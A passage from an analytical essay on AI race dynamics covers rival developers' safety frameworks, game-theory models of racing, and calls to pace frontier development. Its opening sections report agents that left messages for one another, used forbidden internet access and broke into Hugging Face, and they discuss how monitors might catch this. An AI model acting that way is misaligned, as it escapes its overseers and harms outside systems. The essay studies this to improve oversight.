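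The July incident also shows a gap in the case for gradual release. The model mainly responsible was never meant for the public, so a careful launch would have made no difference. OpenAI has since moved toward gradual training, using smaller runs to test its safeguards before the largest one. This is a sensible extension of its argument, but it doesn't address flaws that might appear only at the largest scale.

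### Whether warnings arrive in time

A warning helps only if people can respond before the harm becomes irreversible. At OpenAI, an agent left its first message for other agents on May 12, and in late May an internal team noticed both such messages and forbidden internet access. This was about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, but nobody recognized what the activity meant, and the company didn't start stopping the runs until about eight weeks after the team first noticed it.

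OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff would then have had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false or pause the activity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from this incident, so a fairer test would use a kind of misbehavior that the monitor's designers had never seen.

Outside evaluators could run such tests as unannounced drills. They would have an agent in a sealed environment misbehave a little more each day, and would record when the monitor flagged the behavior, when a person understood it and when someone stopped it. Developers could publish the same times for real incidents, along with the earliest sign later found in the records. Publishing can also warn other developers, as when OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins of its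 own.

The time between the first sign of a problem and serious harm may change over several generations of models, and that trend would be more informative than any single case. If the time shrank from weeks to hours, developers would need automatic shutdowns, because no committee could meet soon enough. If it disappeared, they would have good reason to treat the next large step as irreversible.

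## Does it matter which developer takes the step?

If nobody can take back the next large step, it may matter a great deal which developer takes it. The simple model leaves this out because it gives a step the same true value, V*, whoever acts. In a more realistic model, the step's value depends on who takes it, so V_A is its value to everyone if developer A takes it, and V_B is its value to everyone if developer B does.

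These values could differ even if both developers judge risk equally well. Some safeguards are harder to get around than others, as FAR.AI's tests showed. If a developer's weights are easy to steal, its step may hand the model to people who will use no safeguards. The developers' leaders may have different intentions for very powerful AI, and their government might take control of it. One developer's step may also alarm its rivals into hurrying, while another's has little effect on them.

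The value of taking the step can also depend on who has already taken it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If so, a second developer's step could do some good simply because the first developer would otherwise have no equal.

### Better us than them

Suppose developer A's step is worth −1 and developer B's is worth −2, and B will act with probability 0.6 unless A goes first. The expected value is 0.6 × −2, or −1.2, if A waits, and −1 if A goes first. Going first gains 0.2, although both steps are harmful and A knows it. A hasn't misjudged anything and needn't care about profit, so neither pooling evidence nor better motives would stop A.

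The argument has a hidden premise, which is that A's step replaces B's. The result changes if B might act anyway:

| Effect of A's step on B | Chance that B still acts | Value if A goes first | Value if A waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces B's step | 0% | −1 | −1.2 |
| Makes B's step less likely | 30% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Has no effect on B | 60% | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Makes B's step more likely | 90% | −2.8 | −1.2 |

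Going first helps only if it lowers the chance that B acts by more than V_A/V_B, which is 50 percentage points in this example. If B would still act 10% of the time, the gain disappears. Even if B would have acted eventually, A's step can also do harm by making B act sooner, which leaves safety researchers less time.

Replacement is plausible if the first developer to succeed can stop the others, or if it wins so many customers that they can't raise money. Otherwise, A's model seems unlikely to keep B from building its own. B's investors might instead take A's success as evidence that the step is possible and profitable.

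The argument becomes more dangerous when several developers use it. If five developers each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. Suppose that in the five-developer example the step is worth −1 whoever takes it. Each developer knows the value of its rivals' steps but judges its own with the usual error, and it assumes that going first would replace a rival's step. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival will act, it expects waiting to be worth −0.6, so it acts whenever it rates its own step above −0.6 instead of above zero. Each developer then acts 34% of the time, and at least one acts 88% of the time, compared with 58% in the original example.

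These expectations also reinforce themselves, because a developer that expects a rival to act becomes readier to act itself, which gives its rivals more reason to expect the same. This settles when each developer sees a 92% chance that at least one of its four rivals will act. At least one of the five then takes the step 96% of the time, and those that go ahead have overrated their own step by 0.85 on average. Taking the step in a rival's place brings no benefit here, because all the steps are equally harmful.

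Trust could prevent some of this. With the values in the first example, a developer should go first only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to act. Two developers that each thought they were safer than the other would both wait if they trusted each other to wait, and both rush if they didn't, whatever they thought of the technology.

### Bidders who care who wins

Economists have studied a similar motive in auctions. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996), Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti consider bidders who suffer a loss if somebody else gets the object, and the size of the loss depends on who gets it.

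Suppose two countries have no use for a weapon, but each would lose 10 if the other bought it. Each will bid up to 10 to stop the other from getting it, so one ends up paying about 10 for something it doesn't want. The seller could make even more by keeping the weapon and charging each country almost 10 for a promise not to sell it. It would threaten to sell to the other country if either refused. Jehiel and his coauthors show that keeping the object can be the seller's best choice when the losses are much larger than the object's value to the bidders.

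Neither country has misjudged the weapon. Each acts only because of what the other might do with it, and Shulman describes Musk's reasons for helping to found OpenAI in the same way. But the auction has only one weapon, so whichever country buys it keeps it from the other, whereas a developer that builds a model leaves its rivals free to build their own. AI also has no single seller who could profit by keeping it off the market, so developers would have to arrange any restraint among themselves or through governments.

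### When each project carries its own risk

If developers' steps add to each other instead of replacing each other, the total risk depends on whether the projects fail for the same reasons. Suppose each of five projects has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. If the projects all succeed or all fail, for example because they all depend on the same training method working, the chance is 5%. If about half of each project's risk comes from a shared cause and the rest is independent, the chance is 14%.

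Risk accumulates across projects even without the unilateralist's curse. If five developers all correctly estimate the risk at 5% per project, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one project causes harm is still 23%. Whether the developers' estimates are correlated is a separate question from whether the outcomes are. Developers that share a mistaken theory may all underestimate the danger, yet build systems that fail for unrelated reasons. They may also judge the risk independently but build systems with the same flaw.

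The more correlated the projects' outcomes are, the more truth there is in the excuse that others are doing it anyway. If the outcomes are independent, the fifth project adds 4.1 percentage points to the total risk, nearly as much as the first. If they are perfectly correlated, it adds nothing. The fifth project can also add little when a catastrophe is already likely without it. At an independent risk of 50% per project, it adds only 3.1 points, bringing the total to 97%.

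Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that several AI systems that escaped human control might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code and strategies. That would be worse than if the systems were independent.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Williams and Dreksler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, mainly examine a version of the replacement argument that appears in developers' own rules. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. In practice, a developer might relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues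 find this unusual, and doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The reasoning is sensible if the rival's model already lets anyone cause the harm in question. But a developer would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Capabilities are hard to assess even in a developer's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still working out whether the model had crossed a threshold that required stronger protections. Safeguards are hard to compare because developers keep some of them confidential.

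The third depends on how people choose a model. Suppose there are five equally capable and popular models. One lets through 50% of harmful requests, and the other four let through 1% each. The developers of those four then relax their safeguards until each model lets through 40%, which is still less than the worst model does.

| Attacker | Chance of success with four strict models | Chance of success after they relax |
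|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the weakest model | 50% | 50% |
| Picks a model at random | 11% | 42% |
| Tries all five | 52% | 94% |

(The last row assumes that the safeguards fail independently.) Only the first attacker fits the argument for relaxing. Williams and colleagues give reasons to doubt that attackers are generally like this. Attackers may not know which model is weakest, may find it hard to switch, and can combine models with different strengths. Accidents don't fit the argument either. If a model gives harmful health advice, the damage grows with the number of people using it, even if another model gives the same advice.

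Provisions like these could lower standards suddenly, if one careless developer prompts the others to follow. They could also lower them gradually, through steps that each look small, as in Shulman's argument.

The six provisions differ in how much they allow. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards after rigorously confirming that a rival has developed or released a dangerously capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevents a race all the way to the bottom, but the four developers in the table would satisfy it at 40%.

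OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking this provision. When its safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models, as judged from public evidence about their safeguards. Such evidence is much weaker than the rigorous confirmation the provision requires.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* the first model to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The temptation to match a careless rival could be strong, because OpenAI's new monitoring alone needs roughly 20% more computing power.

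Anthropic has changed its approach more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy made an exception for cases where a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

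The new policy puts some conditions on the replacement argument. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose that risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, describe the benefits of continuing, and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report.

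Anthropic also promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. One is when Anthropic has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. These are roughly the cases in which the replacement argument fails, because either B is unlikely to act or B's step is no worse than A's. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in the most dangerous case, when a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing.

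Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 allowed it to adjust its security levels if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools already available, which could include rivals' models. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two developers released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical, because the other could still cause the harm. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition, and they describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker falls ill after working in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Each company can say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but some courts would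 still hold all five liable.

### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk, which depends on every developer. If one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It hopes that staying in the field will let it set an example, solve technical problems and make the case for regulation.

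Anthropic claims to be a safer replacement for its rivals, and it also hopes to make their steps less harmful. Suppose B still takes its step after A does, but takes more care because of A. With the values used earlier, A would have to reduce the harm of B's step by more than five-sixths to justify its own. But if A's step were worth −0.1 instead of −1, a reduction of about 8% would be enough. Anthropic's case is therefore much stronger if its own models do little harm.

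Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's example has spread. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. But a bad example can spread too. Anthropic broadened its provision about competitors in October 2024, and the other five companies in GovAI's analysis published their own within about six months. Three of them were publishing their first frameworks, so the timing doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic's provision.

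Anthropic's critics think its founders helped create the race they now cite as their reason for staying in it. Before leaving OpenAI, several of them led the work of scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they published research showing how reliably language models improved with more data and computing power. In the critics' view, Google, Meta and Chinese companies weren't about to spend heavily on language models, so this work hastened the competition by years. Founding Anthropic then added another competitor and drew in support from safety-minded researchers and donors. The critics grant that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI but say it shouldn't be judged by that comparison.

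Other critics focus on the company's promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the main change in the February policy is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if another developer has already released one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy, unlike vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities, was an explicit commitment. They told the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. If rivals learn that a careful developer keeps its promises only until doing so would put it at a competitive disadvantage, those promises give them little reason to show restraint.

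The events of 2022 support both sides. Anthropic trained its first Claude model that spring and chose not to release it, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, so one developer's restraint didn't prevent the step. ChatGPT's success then alarmed Google into moving faster, which is what the critics mean by acceleration.

The critics' argument is strongest for the years when very few companies were scaling up language models. At least five American developers now do so, along with several Chinese ones, and Anthropic's departure would probably change the others' plans less than its founders' restraint would have in 2019. So Anthropic could be right that others would go ahead without it now, even if the critics are right about the earlier period. But the founders may have helped to make their early belief that others would soon build such models true by acting on it, and the same could be happening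 again with more dangerous systems.

### Telling replacement from acceleration

Developers' private plans would be the best evidence of how one step affects the next. Each developer could give an outside auditor the dates and budgets of its planned training runs and releases, to be kept sealed until a rival took a major step. It would be evidence of acceleration if the developer then brought its plans forward or raised its budget, and of replacement if it canceled a project. Release dates alone aren't enough to show this, because a developer that launches a model a week after its rival may have chosen the date months before.

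Interruptions that a developer didn't choose are also useful evidence of how rivals respond. When the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days in June, its rivals briefly faced less competition. This gave them less reason to hurry if Anthropic had been driving them to, or a new opportunity if its lead had been discouraging them. But OpenAI was limiting its own release at the White House's request for part of that time, and 19 days is too short to change plans for a large training run, so a longer interruption would be more informative.

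Evaluators could test whether projects succeed or fail together by checking whether a flaw in one developer's model also appears in other developers' models. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some flaws are shared, since models from several developers attacked real systems during tests. Repeating the comparison after each developer has fixed the flaw would show whether the fixes also fail together.

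The claim that strict safeguards merely send attackers elsewhere is easier to test. Developers could compare records of the accounts they ban for attempted misuse, with privacy protections, to see how many of those users try again with a rival and succeed. If most gave up or failed, a rival's weaker safeguards would be a poor reason for a developer to relax its own.

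## Do all developers have the same at stake?

A developer that thinks a step is harmful may still take it if it would make enough money by doing so. The simple model excludes this case by assuming that all developers share a goal. We can drop that assumption by giving each developer a private stake, g, which is what it gains or loses by taking the step, apart from the step's value to everyone. The developer then goes ahead when the sum of g and its estimate of that value is positive.

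Suppose one developer in the five-developer example stands to gain 0.5 from the step. It takes the step whenever it rates the step above −0.5, which happens 31% of the time instead of 16%, and the chance that somebody acts rises from 58% to 65%. If all five stand to gain 0.5, the chance is 84%.

Private losses make the harmful step less likely. A developer that causes harm may face lawsuits or lose its reputation, and its leaders would also suffer in a catastrophe. If each of the five developers would lose 0.5 by acting, the chance of the step falls to 29%. If only one would lose 0.5, the chance falls to 53%, and even a ruinous penalty for that developer would leave it at 50%, because the other four can still act. By contrast, a large enough gain for one developer makes the step almost certain. Unequal stakes therefore raise the chance of the step even when they average zero. With two developers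 gaining 0.5, two losing 0.5 and one with no stake, the chance is 65%.

A developer's profit can act as a stake of 0.5 even if it is much less than half the harm to the world. If one unit stands for $1 trillion, a profit of $5 billion is 0.005 units. But a developer that cares as much about one cent of its own as about a dollar of other people's gives that profit 100 times as much weight, so it acts as a stake of 0.5.

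### Error or incentive

Better information would stop a developer that acts by mistake, but it might not stop one that acts for gain. Here all five developers have the same stake in a step worth −1:

| Private stake of each | Each uses its own estimate | All use the pooled estimate | All know the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 29% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 0 | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| +0.5 | 84% | 13% | 0% |
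| +1.5 | 99.7% | 87% | 100% |

With a stake of +0.5, the developers still do harm only by mistake, but they need better information than before to avoid it. With a stake of +1.5, they hold back only when their estimates are too pessimistic, so perfect information makes the harmful step certain.

The obvious way to tell the two apart is to show a developer good evidence that the step is harmful and see whether it stops. This test is less reliable if the developer's stake also leads to motivated reasoning, because the developer might then sincerely say it was unconvinced.

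### When a small advantage decides the outcome

In some auctions even a tiny private advantage has an enormous effect. The economist Paul Klemperer explained this in *Auctions with Almost Common Values* (1998) using the wallet game. Two people each look in their own wallet, then bid for a prize equal to the total in both wallets. The price rises until one of them drops out. Each can sensibly stay in until the price is twice what their own wallet holds. Someone with $40 stays in until $80, because a rival who follows the same rule and drops out at $80 also has $40, so the prize is worth exactly $80.

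Suppose that bidder A gets an extra $1 for winning. A can stay in slightly longer. B knows that beating A now means A's wallet holds less than it would have before, so B drops out sooner. That makes B's exit less worrying to A, who stays in longer still. This process never settles, because two bidders who might drop out at the same price must both be breaking even there, and the prize is always worth $1 more to A. In equilibrium A always wins, often at a low price. Klemperer applied the idea to takeovers and to sales of radio spectrum, such as the 1995 auction in which Pacific Telephone's existing business in California gave it an edge for the Los Angeles license.

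Developers that reason from the decisive case face a similar but much weaker spiral. Under the assumptions behind the 2016 thresholds, two developers would each require an estimate of at least 0.54 before taking a step. Suppose one of them gains 0.1 from taking a step that the other has passed up. Its threshold falls to 0.22, while the other's rises to 0.71, because restraint by a more eager rival is stronger evidence that the step is bad. Yet the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 rises only from 12% to 15%.

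The spiral dies out because the developers aren't bidding against each other. In the auction, both bidders must break even in the same event, a tie. Each developer instead considers the event in which it favors the step and the other doesn't. This event is different for each developer, so both can break even with different stakes. Klemperer's result therefore doesn't apply to developers that mostly want the common good. It applies better to their competition for customers and capital, where a developer with a visible edge might deter rivals. That would leave fewer developers to make a mistake, but the remaining developer would have the most to gain.

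### A catastrophe that nobody can avoid by waiting

The fear of dying in a catastrophe restrains a developer only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out what happens when it doesn't. Two rivals can each deploy AGI, at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. Their payoffs are

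leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. If the difference, (1 − 2S)πV − I, is positive, leading is better than following, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the system costs 1, is worth 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 100 in a disaster. The leader can expect −13 and the follower −20, so each would rather lead, although both would get zero if neither deployed. If each side lost 1,000 instead, the payoffs would be −193 and −200, and leading would still be better by 7. Tan calls the range of system values in which this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from 1.25 to 26.25, and multiplying the disaster loss by ten raises the upper limit to about 251. This is the limiting case of Shulman's marginal-risk argument,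 in which a developer that goes first adds no risk.

If a developer believes it is safer than its rival, the disaster affects the comparison again, but in the wrong direction, because the developers that worry most about it have the most reason to hurry. A ten-point advantage in π strengthens the case for leading by 10 when the loss from the disaster is 100, and by 100 when the loss is 1,000.

Tan's result depends heavily on what a developer expects to happen if it waits. He assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will deploy. Suppose instead that, if the developer waits, either the rival deploys or nobody does. In the example, going first is then better only if the probability that the rival deploys is above 65%, or above 96.5% if the disaster is ten times as large. So greater danger does deter a developer that sees a real chance its rival will hold back.

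Other models reach the same conclusion. Tan describes a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that it describes rivals who haven't yet started racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* goes further and concludes that a state would pause even while its rival raced if losing control would do enough harm. The danger can deter racing in that model because racing creates it, so a state that pauses stops adding to it. A smaller prize for the winner, or more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, also makes pausing more attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a high enough hazard also makes joint pacing stable.

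The models differ mainly in whether one developer's restraint changes anything, which probably depends on what the developer refrains from doing. A developer that skips a reckless training run removes the risk of that run, but one that declines to deploy a system first may remove almost no risk if a rival will deploy the same thing next month.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training after the summer's break-ins, which is some evidence against this prediction. But the halts lasted only a few weeks, and they are a weak test because neither company gave up its chance of being first.

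Tan proposes a penalty for unsafe deployment and a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. In the example, the loser's share would have to be about 49% for the leader to wait as long as society would want. The penalty would have to be 200, twice one side's loss from the disaster, and Tan admits that no company could post that much in advance if the disaster were global. Under his formula, a developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but his text proposes taking the penalty from anyone who deploys without certification. If a developer were certain to pay, a penalty of 40 would be enough.

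### What different developers stand to gain

Anthropic depends almost entirely on AI, so it has a lot to lose by falling behind. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million and has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the plan works only if revenue keeps growing quickly. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company also claims in its filing for a stock market listing that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. If that is right, Anthropic would lose more by skipping this step than any other, even though it is one of the most dangerous.

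Such a company also has more to lose from a scandal. A year-long order like the one that took its best models off the market in June could ruin it, while Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, would survive. They could also survive being second. Their stakes are still large, because a rival's AI might take over the searches and attention that their advertising depends on.

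Some large companies profit from a competitor's progress. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes an Amazon filing that raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in one quarter. SpaceX, which owns xAI, charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract running to May 2029, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. These ties work a little like Tan's prize-sharing, because they weaken the investor's or supplier's motive to be first but give it a reason to want somebody to go ahead.

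A developer that publishes its weights can't charge for every use of its model, so it has to gain in other ways, such as selling cloud computing or advice, or taking customers from rivals that charge more. Alibaba, which has a cloud business, announced over $53 billion of investment in its pursuit of superintelligence. Price competition already affects leading developers such as Anthropic, whose price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A slowdown that restricted published weights would threaten the whole strategy of a developer that relies on publishing them, whereas a company selling access to models on its own servers might welcome it.

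State-backed developers can run losses for years, and their potential gains are mainly military and political. Their situation is the closest to Tan's model, in which the loser forfeits its sovereignty and not just a market. A government is also responsible for more of the people a global catastrophe would harm. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so a Chinese government that valued every citizen's life would count a much larger share of the harm as its own loss than a company's shareholders would. It is unclear whether any government reasons this way.

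The people who decide may not have the same stake as their company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees who can elect most of its board are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so their g in the model would be zero. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and many of them own stock.

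### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

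More than 1,300 employees had signed the statement by August 4 (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Axios reported. Support was much weaker elsewhere. In a copy of the launch-day list posted online (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), Anthropic had 533 of the 1,134 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. All other employers, including xAI and every Chinese developer, had 18 in total.

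In September, Amodei went beyond asking for tools and argued for slowing down now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had done little damage only because they weren't more capable. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

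Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. In his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each developer with access like an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The private-stake model predicts this, since admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice for a company compared with slowing down while its rivals don't.

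### Whom a slowdown would protect

Critics replied that the plan suits Anthropic too well. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says, but notes that Amodei leads the company that is winning the race and wasn't worried enough to delay its stock market listing. Karpf thinks Anthropic favors regulation that gives it an advantage, such as rules that make its rivals adopt tests it already runs. He also argues that banks tolerate supervisors only when the law requires it, so he expects the evaluators to end up either outmatched or hoping for a job at Anthropic.

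In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the cruder charge that developers invented the danger for profit. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Amodei was debating the risk in 2013, before he worked in the industry, and in 2017 he said publicly that he hoped competing organizations could be made to cooperate.

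This is convincing evidence that Amodei is sincere, but Karpf had already granted that. A developer can correctly believe that a slowdown would be good for everyone and still prefer the version that preserves its lead, so the details of its proposal are more revealing than its sincerity. A cap on everyone's rate of progress would preserve the current order, while a cap on the level of capability would make the leader wait and let others catch up, as the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's game. Anthropic's policy chief also called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would hurt Chinese rivals without directly hurting Anthropic. Anthropic's support for a capability cap that would bind it first would be much better evidence of good faith.

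### Have the developers passed the lobbying test?

Barnett expected developers that felt trapped to lobby for a general slowdown while racing in the meantime, and he knew of none that did. Two developers have since done something close to this. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. OpenAI followed with a proposal for an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic has also said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as quoted in Lawfare. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to pace alone, which is consistent with Anthropic being trapped, because a trapped developer would refuse too.

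The evidence is weaker where a law would bind developers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill stronger than the existing Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than nothing. A company desperate for rules to slow everyone would probably have asked for more, though it might have settled for what it thought Congress would pass.

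Others question whether developers need a government at all. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged them to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with independent verification, because AI was moving faster than governments could. One obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The article in Lawfare argues that real and perceived uncertainty about the law discourages developers from cooperating on safety, and Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Antitrust law is a fair excuse for not signing a joint limit on output, but a weaker one for not publishing the exact conditions under which a company would slow down, since a company can do that without any agreement with a rival.

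OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore partly passed the test. For Google and Meta, the only evidence is signatures from staff and some supportive remarks from executives, and there is no such evidence for the Chinese developers. One developer that would rather race is enough to create a trap, so two willing companies don't show that a general slowdown is achievable.

Sealed forecasts could measure developers' private stakes as well as their accuracy. If each developer recorded its estimate of a step's value to everyone before deciding whether to take it, an outside body could see how low an estimate each developer was willing to act on. A developer that went ahead despite an estimate of −0.5 would show that it had a private stake of at least 0.5, whatever its reasons. If companies that depend on AI for their income took steps that equally worried developers with other income turned down, money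 would be the likely cause, and sharing more evidence about the danger would do little to change their decisions.

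## Can developers know what their rivals believe about risk?

Developers usually can't see when a rival decides against a step. A canceled training run, unlike a release, doesn't make news unless the developer announces it. When Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in the summer of 2026, outsiders learned of the pause because the company told them. In the simple model, developers know nothing of each other's judgments. Real developers know a little, but they see far more of the steps their rivals take than of the steps their rivals reject.

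### Restraint that nobody sees

Suppose a step is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and one developer estimates its value at +1. With the usual errors, that estimate is 7.4-to-1 evidence that the step is good. Its four rivals haven't taken the step. How much this should worry the developer depends on whether they ever examined it:

| Chance that each rival has examined the step | Evidence from the four rivals' inaction | Combined odds |
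|---|---|---|
| 100% | 790 to 1 against | 107 to 1 against |
| 90% | 155 to 1 against | 21 to 1 against |
| 50% | 6.4 to 1 against | 1.2 to 1 in favor |
| 10% | 1.3 to 1 against | 5.5 to 1 in favor |

The table assumes that the rivals judge independently and act on any positive estimate. The developer should hold back in the first two rows and go ahead in the last two, but it can't determine from its own tests which row it is in.

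A developer also needs to know how many others could act, because the threshold it should use rises with their number. Its count would miss a secret state project or a company whose best model is unreleased. The developer also needs to know why others hold back. Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model in 2022 could have served as a warning to OpenAI only if OpenAI had known about the decision and that danger was the reason for it.

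### Why asking is not enough

A developer could ask its rivals what they think, but they may not answer truthfully. A rival may exaggerate the danger to slow others down or to invite rules that suit it, or play the danger down to reassure investors, customers or regulators.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication in which the sender knows more than the receiver and messages don't directly affect either side's payoff. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives a simple version that fits two developers well. Let t be the danger of a step, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The sender knows t. The receiver doesn't, and chooses a level of caution, y. The receiver wants y to equal t, but the sender wants it to equal t + b, where b is positive, perhaps because a more cautious rival is a weaker competitor. Each side's loss is the square of the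 distance between y and the level it wants.

Say the bias, b, is 0.05. If the receiver believed any number it heard, the sender would always report 0.05 too much, so the receiver would stop believing the numbers. It can still believe vaguer messages. Suppose the sender says only "low", when t is below 0.4, or "high", when it is above. The receiver then sets its caution level at the middle of the matching range, 0.2 or 0.7. A sender that sees a danger of exactly 0.4 wants a caution level of 0.45, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. The sender prefers "low" when the danger is below 0.4 and "high" when it is above, so it tells the truth.

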